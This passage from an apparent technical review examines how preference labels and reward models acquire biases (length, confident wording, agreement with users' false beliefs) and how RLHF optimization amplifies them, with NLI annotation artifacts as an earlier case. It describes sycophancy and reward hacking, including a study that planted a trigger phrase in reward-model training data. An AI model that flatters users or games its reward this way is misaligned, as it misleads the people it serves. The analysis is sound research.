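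Ratings can also vary more than choices do. A rater in a harsh mood may score every answer 20 points lower and still prefer the same one in each pair. The inconsistency in PRISM's ratings therefore probably overstates how often its raters would have reversed a direct comparison.

Ghafouri and colleagues did find that inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, but in another dataset, PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. The less consistent raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency did not average out. Part of the gap could arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear which group was right, and the raters were judging users' requests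 instead of choosing between answers.

### Labels that a model reversed

Xu and colleagues used a reward model to choose which labels to change, which let them change far more than human judges could have reviewed. They trained the model on all the original labels and then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. No expert checked the flips before they used the new labels as the correct answers when testing another method, which selects doubtful labels for people to review.

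Even a reward model that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly would disagree with many labels, so these percentages are not simply error rates. When one answer scores one point higher, 27% of raters still choose the other, out of carelessness or different tastes. Flipping those labels replaces their choices with the majority's.

To test whether the flips helped, Xu and colleagues trained language models on both versions of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's. On HH-RLHF, the trained model won 51.0% of comparisons with the original labels and 55.7% with the flipped ones. On TL;DR, its win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 4,000 test prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled.

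That is plausible where the errors are random, because the majority is then usually right. With a systematic error, flipping makes the labels worse. In the earlier antibiotics example, raters chose the agreeing answer in 73% of the mixed pairs. Flipping would reverse the 27% in which the rater had chosen the correction, so all the labels on the mixed pairs would be wrong.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also got better reward models by reversing some labels. They started with 40 million pairs and discarded 14 million, then added some of those back with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Models did the large-scale filtering, guided by human-checked examples, so the discarded 35%, like the 25% for HH-RLHF, is not a measured human error rate.

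### Why checking raters against experts often fails

Companies that buy preference labels commonly have an expert inspect a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyzed how well this works. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. An attentive rater prefers answer A with probability p, and the expert prefers it with probability q. The chance that they agree is:

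P(agreement) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

If nine out of ten people would prefer A, so that p and q are both 0.9, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time. About ten comparisons are enough to tell them apart. If p and q are both 0.55, however, the attentive rater agrees 50.5% of the time, barely more often than the coin-flipper, and telling them apart would take roughly 40,000 comparisons.

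Many real comparisons are this close. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert who knows what share of people would prefer each answer would need to inspect about 100 to 500 labels to judge one rater reliably. The researchers argue that this much checking would be impractical for a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, since the company could hire the experts to do the labeling instead.

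They propose giving raters some comparisons twice and checking whether the choices match. This costs less and works even when people's preferences differ. But it detects only carelessness, so a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every time, and a company that pays bonuses for consistency would reward that habit. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

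The agreement formula shows how an expert could detect a mistake that raters share. In the antibiotics example, attentive raters choose the correction 27% of the time. If the expert chooses it 95% of the time, the two agree on only 29% of such pairs, which is below the 50% expected from coin-flipping. But if these pairs make up a small part of a rater's work, they lower the rater's average agreement only a little, which looks like slight inattention. To see the mistake, the company would have to group the results by type of comparison instead of by rater.

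### From an error rate to a direction

The overall error rate sets an upper limit on the systematic error in a dataset, but no lower limit. If 5% of the labels are wrong, bias can account for at most that 5%, though those errors could be concentrated in one kind of comparison and make most of its labels wrong. Even a 40% error rate could consist entirely of noise. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias, because raters can make the same mistake.

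To find out whether labeling errors favor certain kinds of answers, researchers have to record the answers' features as well as the errors, as Hosking and colleagues did for tone. They could do the same for preference labels by sorting the relabeled pairs by which answer was longer, more confident or more agreeable, then comparing the error rates.

Finding out whether labeling mistakes favor one kind of answer takes many more pairs than estimating the overall error rate. Suppose a check of 50 labels finds 20 mistakes, and 14 of them favor the longer answer. If mistakes were equally likely to favor the longer or the shorter answer, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. With 200 mistakes, a split of 140 to 60 would be very unlikely by chance. Influence functions estimate how much each training pair affects a reward model's scores, which can help researchers choose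 pairs to relabel. However, the error rate among pairs chosen this way does not represent the whole dataset.

These studies also cover only public data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes in its list of open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as information. He adds that nobody can measure whether the resulting models behave as the raters' instructions specified, because commercial work is closed.

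## Annotation artifacts in language benchmarks as an earlier case

Around 2018, researchers found that a program could answer many questions in two popular tests of language understanding after reading only half of each question. The question writers had fallen into habits, and programs trained on their work had learned those habits. The tests and programs are now out of date, but this is a well-documented case of models exploiting a flaw in ordinary-looking data.

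The task was *natural language inference*. A system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction).

### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 550,000 pairs of sentences. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. Since workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, any trick they used to produce contradictions became a sign of the contradiction label.

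*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) described these tricks. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, a worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock, which is vaguer than the caption and so still true. The neutral hypothesis added a motive, that the woman was providing for her family. The contradiction said she was not taking money for her sticks.

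Over hundreds of thousands of sentences, "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction, and general words such as "animal" became signs of entailment. "Sleeping" pointed to contradiction because a sleeping person can't be doing what most captions describe. Length was also informative, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Some of the annotators' habits may have come from their instructions, which included an example that turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

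Researchers call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. They reflect how people produced the data more than how language works. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues therefore trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels, to measure how well the artifacts predicted the labels. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently did the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Such a classifier is called a *hypothesis-only baseline*. The table shows how often each method chose the right label.

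| Method | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres as in training | MultiNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Gururangan and colleagues' classifier | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues' classifier | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

These results show that a shortcut was available, but not that models with access to both sentences used it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into "easy" ones, which their classifier had answered correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. It must have used the premise to do so well on the hard questions, but the easy ones raised its overall score to 86.5%. The hard questions may also have been harder for other reasons, so artifacts may not explain the whole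 gap.

On six of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, their classifier did better than a baseline that always chose the most common label. Not all of these successes came from artifacts. Some hypotheses in one dataset claimed that a person or thing was sentient, and anyone can reject such a claim about a campaign without reading the premise. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. In three of the five datasets where people had only judged pairs they were given, the classifier did no better than the baseline.

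### The word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were also using a shortcut that involved both sentences, predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples fitted this rule and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

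The researchers built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 examples in which the hypothesis used only words from the premise. In half of them, the rule gave the wrong answer. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. They later added 30,000 new examples built on the same patterns as HANS to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%, and retrained the models. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with ranges covering three variants of the overlap rule.

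| Test | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and HANS-like examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI test | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| HANS, where the rule is right | 95–99% | about 100% |
| HANS, where the rule is wrong | 4–16% | about 100% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on HANS. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of it. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well whether the word-overlap rule gave the right or wrong answer, so it doesn't seem to have misled them.

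The near-perfect scores after retraining may partly reflect memorized sentence patterns. When McCoy and colleagues left some patterns out of the added examples, BERT did well on some of the missing patterns and failed on others. In one run, the added examples included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses. It may have replaced the overlap shortcut with a new one that treats a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

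HANS may also exaggerate how much models relied on overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested models on the MultiNLI evaluation examples with high overlap and no entailment. BERT got 82.5% of these right, but only 12.9% of the comparable HANS examples. For RoBERTa, a stronger model, the figures were 93.6% and 56.2%. Neither test isolates the effect of overlap. HANS contains grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain some of the failures, and cues such as negation may have made the MultiNLI examples easier.

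*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only model to show what a classifier can learn without the premise.

### Shortcut learning

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the label is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts. An image classifier recognized cows partly by the grass around them and failed when a cow stood somewhere else. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal marker on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

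"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position instead of shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once position no longer matched shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network could not have learned from them that its makers intended it to use shape.

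In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) made the stronger claim that when a benchmark is meant to test language understanding, any correlation between a single simple feature and the label is an artifact. For example, the word "amazing" really is more common in favorable film reviews, but a review can also say that a film was far from amazing. A competent reader works out what the words mean together, so a test of that ability should not let anyone predict the answer from one word.

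They also modeled how artifacts arise. Suppose that a word is equally compatible with positive and negative labels, but the people creating the data discard a share r of the negative examples that contain it. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with a positive label is:

P(positive | word) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share is 50%, and with r = 0.5 it is 67%. Collecting more examples in the same way gives a more precise estimate of 67% but never brings it back to 50%. Adding writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they share a habit, perhaps because they all read the same instructions. Similarly, adding raters doesn't help if they share a mistake.

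Gardner and colleagues found artifacts of this kind in many SNLI words, even "for" and "there". But correlation alone may be too broad a test for harmful shortcuts. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, pointed out that if reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the first correlation depends on the tastes of a particular group of reviewers. He concluded that telling the two kinds of correlation apart takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics. Joshi and colleagues similarly noted that a model has to use the word "not" to recognize many contradictions, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

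### Why a high test score was not a warning

Developers normally set aside a random part of a dataset and test the model on it. This shows whether the model has only memorized its training examples, but it can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on the training and test data.

McCoy and colleagues' counts show that a wrong rule could lower a model's test score only slightly. Of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, 261 contradicted the overlap rule, or less than 0.07%. A test set of 10,000 examples drawn in the same way would contain about seven, so a model could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. Likewise, the retraining that raised BERT's worst HANS scores from under 20% to about 100% changed its ordinary test score by only 0.3 points.

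The hypothesis-only baselines used ordinary test data but withheld the premise, which an honest solution needs. McCoy and colleagues showed that models given both sentences followed the overlap rule, but to do so they had to suspect the rule first and then build examples where it gave the wrong label.

### How far the comparison applies to reward models

A reward model can learn a shortcut in the same way. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices equally well in the training comparisons and in those set aside for testing. Deng and Yang (2024) made this connection in a blog post, using length as an example of what they called "data-induced reward hacking". A rule that always chooses the longer answer is the counterpart of a hypothesis-only baseline.

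Most of the labels in the inference datasets were right. Gururangan and colleagues stressed that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. For example, the sentence saying that a woman was not taking money for her sticks did contradict its caption. Gardner and colleagues describe the difference between biased and unbiased data as *covariate shift*, meaning that how often each input occurs changes but its correct label does not. A system with perfect understanding would still have scored close to 100% on SNLI, so the benchmark didn't penalize understanding, although it was too easy to pass by other means.

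A preference test with systematic label errors penalizes a reward model that favors the correct answer. In the antibiotics example, raters picked the answer that agreed with the user's false belief in 73% of the mixed pairs. On new pairs judged by similar raters, a reward model that always favored agreement would match 73% of the labels, and one that always favored the correction would match 27%. A developer who picked the model with the higher score would pick the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues could repair their training data because, unlike these raters, they knew the right labels for the examples they added.

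When the longer answers really are better, as they nearly always were in *JudgmentBench*, labels that favor them are correct, and the inference case is a closer match.

A policy trained against a reward model also differs from a classifier in that it writes more of whatever the reward model favors. A classifier that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction doesn't change how many sentences contain the word. *RRM* (2024) demonstrated the risk by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in a reward model's training data. It then added the same kind of phrase to some of another model's answers and applied best-of-N. An ordinary reward model was more vulnerable to the phrase than one trained with the paper's method for resisting artifacts.

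A policy's exploits can also become easier to spot because the policy changes what it produces. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared answers by their internal representations in a reward model. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking formed a group separate from both the starting model's answers and the trained model's normal ones. An artifact in a fixed benchmark never stands out this way. But a policy that only gives a common kind of answer more often, like the one in the antibiotics example, may not produce a separate group.

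Finally, inference questions have fairly clear answers. The linguists could score 97% on HANS because grammar determines who paid whom, whereas experts often disagree about which of two answers is better. Gardner and colleagues' argument also assumes that no single feature should determine the label. This makes sense for inference, but a reader in a hurry may reasonably prefer an answer because it is short. Researchers have to say what the answers are for before they can call length a shortcut in preference data. A HANS for reward models is therefore easiest to build where facts determine which answer is better, as they do for antibiotics and the flu.

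## Length, confidence and agreement in reward models

A reward model learns any feature that helps to predict raters' choices, whether or not its developers want answers with that feature. To see why, suppose the score is a sum of terms, one for each feature that an answer may have, such as being truthful or agreeing with the user. For a pair of answers A and B, let φᵢ be +1 if only A has feature i, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if they don't differ. The Bradley-Terry rule becomes:

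P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

αᵢ is the number of points that feature i adds to an answer's score. When the formula best fits the raters' choices, it predicts as many wins for answers with a given feature over answers without it as those answers actually won. If agreeing answers win more often than the other features can explain, agreement must get a positive α, whatever the raters' reasons were.

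A neural reward model learns its features during training instead of being given a list of them. Its last layer still computes a weighted sum of those features.

### Agreement in the labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted this formula to 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The formula predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

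No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so an answer that corrects a mistaken user gains for being truthful but loses for disagreeing with the user.

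Sharma and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of answers, in which a well-written answer confirmed a user's mistaken belief and the other corrected it. The models usually favored the correction, but they favored the sycophantic answer in what the researchers call a "non-negligible" fraction of cases. Human judges showed the same pattern.

The researchers also changed the input to the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 so that the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-N selection produced more truthful answers with this input than with the ordinary one. The reward model could therefore detect some truthful answers that it had not ranked first with the ordinary input.

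Users are often right, however, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF and in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons where the answers differed in agreeableness. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, it won about 52%.

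They then sorted the comparisons by type of claim and measured how much more often the more agreeable answer won than lost. For valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, the difference was 14.5 percentage points. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether labels favor agreement with a mistaken user therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

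Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that if a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels could correctly favor agreement and still teach a reward model to favor agreement in general. The model would then have learned a shortcut, as the classifiers trained on SNLI did. The 2023 analysis can't distinguish this from a systematic label error, because its agreement feature covered both true and false beliefs.

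### Length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One is from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four score near the top of current benchmarks. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline but not a base model, and the fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI.

| Reward model | Favored correct over wrong answer, ordinary length | Favored correct over wrong answer, correct one padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged | Followed a user's wrong suggestion |
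|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |

For the length test, the researchers had a language model attempt grade-school math problems many times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A good reward model might score a padded solution lower than the original, but it should not score it below the incorrect one.

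The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was padded reflects a preference for long answers. Padding instead lowered the newer models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, though they still preferred the padded correct solution to the short wrong one in 56% to 71% of pairs.

The newer models don't always penalize length. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, all five generally gave longer answers higher scores, perhaps because many of those answers were better. When the four newer models scored 64 ordinary attempts at the same mathematics problem, length and score were almost unrelated. The penalty may apply mainly to solutions that are unusually long for an easy problem. If such solutions are rare in the training data, this error fits the off-distribution explanation better than the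 DeBERTa model's simple preference for length does.

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers overcorrecting when they curated their training data to remove the old preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they did not train a model on uncurated data to check. The base model also seems to matter, since the loss ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points among the three Skywork models. The DeBERTa model probably learned its preference from raters who liked long answers, though the experiment didn't examine its labels.

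### Confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favor answers that state high confidence, a preference that labels are unlikely to have taught directly. The researchers told reward models that answers would end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

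According to Leng and colleagues, reward model training datasets generally contain no confidence scores. The preference for high scores must therefore come from how the model generalizes. The model may be extending a preference for confident wording that it learned from labels, or it may associate high confidence with quality because of its earlier training on web text.

Training labels can reverse a reward model's preference for high confidence on bad answers. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model on pairs in which the preferred response had a high confidence score if the answer was good and a low one if it was bad. Afterward, the model favored low confidence on bad answers, and its choices between answers without scores hardly changed. This shows that the preference can be corrected, but it doesn't identify the cause.

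Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confident wording by comparing answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, every model scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one more than half the time.

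All five models also scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones overall, although a hedged mistake is less misleading. In the only exception among the individual tests, the AllenAI model scored the hedged mistake higher in 63% of cases. The preference for unhedged statements depended little on whether a model could answer the question. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Skywork model built on Llama scored the unhedged version of the correct answer higher 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't.

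Hedged sentences, unlike numerical scores, occur in ordinary answers, so raters could have taught this preference. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study noticed the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, and labels from people like them would favor confidence. A reward model could also learn to penalize hedging from accurate labels, if most plainly worded answers in the dataset are right and most hedged ones are less useful. Separating these explanations would require sorting the training pairs by both wording and correctness.

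### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. They kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

The DeBERTa model followed wrong suggestions 63% of the time and correct ones only 60% of the time, so the extra sentence may have caused some of its errors by confusing it. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the AllenAI model, which followed 58% of wrong suggestions and over 99% of correct ones.

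Raters' labels are one possible source of this behavior, but a reward model may also inherit it from the language model on which it is built. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open language models, saved at different stages of training. Even the models trained only on text shifted their answers toward a claim in the prompt, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But the tendency to give up a correct answer after the user objects mostly appeared later in training. Fein and colleagues' test places the suggestion in the question, so the behavior it tests resembles the one Yao and colleagues found even in models trained only on text.

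*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of sycophancy to compare three open models before and after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Both studies measured language models that write answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

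The results for the five reward models are some evidence that both the base model and the later training matter. The AllenAI model and one of the Skywork models both use Llama 3.1 8B as a base, but the first followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time and the second 31%. The difference must come from their later training. The three Skywork models all had the same later training, and their rates varied from 24% to 43%, so the base model matters too.

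### The style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards vary with how much an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. They used 4,800 answers that 24 models wrote to real users' prompts. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Some were much larger, such as the correlation of 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accounts for about 14%. All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, had their highest correlation with that Qwen model's style, so a reward model's preference for the style of its own base model can't be the main explanation.

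The researchers suspect that reward models learn to favor styles that are common in their training data. But answers that resemble Qwen's may be better on average, and the correlation doesn't control for quality. The evidence leaves more doubt about this bias than about any other in the study, both about its origin and about whether it is an error.

### Biases along a single direction

Fein and colleagues divide these biases into two classes by how a reward model represents them internally. Just before computing a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. A *direction* is a way of changing those numbers together. To find the direction for hedging, the researchers took the difference between the average list for many hedged answers and the average list for the same answers stated flatly. If a single direction represents the bias, developers can subtract that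 direction from the representation without retraining the model.

Simple biases include length, hedging and position (favoring an option because of where it appears in a list). Sycophancy and sensitivity to style are complex biases and are hard to correct this way.

As a separate check, the researchers trained linear classifiers to recognize each feature from the models' internal activations. They scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the feature above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. In the AllenAI model, removing one direction lowered the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509, so a linear classifier could find almost no remaining information about length. In the smallest Skywork model, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so even length may occupy several directions.

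The sycophancy classifiers instead had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. Their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 before the researchers removed anything. The reward models may therefore represent agreement quite clearly, but they don't clearly distinguish mistaken agreement from correct agreement. This would explain why removing the agreement direction also affects cases where the user is right.

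Style fits the division less clearly. The classifiers partly detected it, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85, and removing one direction brought four of the five models close to chance, much as it did for length.

The two classes describe how hard a bias is to remove, which indicates little about its source. A reward model could store a bias along one direction whether the bias came from a label error it learned faithfully or from a mistaken generalization.

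### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closest to tracing biases back to training labels. They studied four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and three general language models acting as judges. For each of five features (length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness), they used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version had more of the feature but was otherwise much the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

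The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, while random choices would conflict in 50%. For reward models, the rate was about 15% on list formatting but over 50% on jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, though frequently in different pairs. Language models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

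Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used lists, it was labeled the better answer 65.5% of the time. The human judges in the experiment also preferred lists, so here the reward models seem to have learned a real preference from the labels.

In the training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. Human judges favored jargon less often in the rewritten pairs. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expertise, which raters reward, while a rewrite adds jargon without adding expertise. If so, the labels are mostly sound, and the reward model errs by rewarding the jargon itself. The conflict was also large for vagueness, but the researchers report no comparable imbalance in the labels there, and the source of that conflict remains unclear.

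Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify slight patterns in the labels. The opposite signs show that the models and people disagree, but the size of the +0.36 is harder to interpret, because the measure records only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% exactly would score jargon just 0.18 points higher, but in pairs that differ only in jargon, it would still choose the jargon every time.

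## How optimization turns a mild bias into a dominant behavior

Even if a reward model scores one kind of answer only slightly above another, the optimized policy may give the favored kind most of the time. Optimization multiplies the odds of the favored answer by a factor that depends on the score difference and grows exponentially with the tilt strength β. Shapira and colleagues derived this mechanism for sycophancy, but most of their results apply to any feature of an answer.

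### Reweighting the base policy

For a given prompt x, one policy achieves the highest possible value of the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of e^(β·r) over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, we can rewrite the objective for any policy π as:

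(1/β) · ln Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

Only the second term, a penalty, depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_β. If one response scores a point more than another, this policy multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β, while responses with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities.

Now let g(x, y) be 1 if a response has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's share of responses changes by:

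new share − old share = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z(x)

The feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the base policy's responses with the feature have larger weights e^(β·r), on average, than those without it. The feature doesn't have to cause the higher reward. If a reward model favors long answers and answers that agree with the user tend to be longer, optimization will make agreement more common too.

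If the feature has a share p under the base policy, the change is also equal to:

new share − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here m₁ is the average weight of responses with the feature and m₀ is the average weight of those without it. In terms of odds, the rule is simpler:

new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

The same ratio determines the size of the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose as a remedy.

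The factor p(1 − p) is zero when no base response has the feature, so this mechanism can only amplify what the base policy already does. The factor is also zero when every response has the feature, and largest when half do. Shapira and colleagues note that optimization has almost nothing to amplify when the base policy is sure of its facts regardless of what the user believes.

### From 30% to 76%

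In the earlier antibiotics example, 30% of the base policy's answers agreed with the user's false belief, and raters preferred the agreeing answer in 73% of mixed pairs. Suppose instead that raters prefer it in 60% of mixed pairs and that the reward depends only on agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, agreeing answers then score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points, higher.

With β = 5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^(5 × 0.405), which is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. They rise from 30:70, or 0.43, to about 3.25, which means that the policy now agrees about 76% of the time. The KL divergence is:

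0.765 · ln(0.765/0.30) + 0.235 · ln(0.235/0.70) ≈ 0.46 nats

The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the rise in agreement adds about 0.19 points to the average reward and the penalty subtracts 0.46/5, or about 0.09 points. The table shows the results at other tilt strengths.

| Tilt strength β | Share of agreeing answers | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 0 |
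| 1 | 39% | 0.02 nats |
| 2 | 49% | 0.08 nats |
| 5 | 76% | 0.46 nats |
| 10 | 96% | 1.01 nats |

Agreement can exceed the raters' 60%. Another round of training, starting from the new policy, would multiply the odds of agreement again.

The starting share matters as much as the strength of the tilt. With β = 5 and the same raters, agreement that starts at 50% would rise to 88%, but agreement that starts at 1% would rise only to 7%. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would rise to less than eight in a million. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a related effect called preference collapse. If the base policy favors one of two responses by 99 to 1, the preferences of people who favor the other can have almost no effect on KL-regularized training. With β = 1, a 60/40 preference for the rarer response would raise its share only from 1%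 to 1.5%.

Best-of-N leads to a similar result without any exponential. A response wins if none of the other N − 1 samples scores higher. If U is the share of base responses that score no higher than a given response, this happens with probability U^(N−1), and the change in a feature's share is:

new share − old share = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

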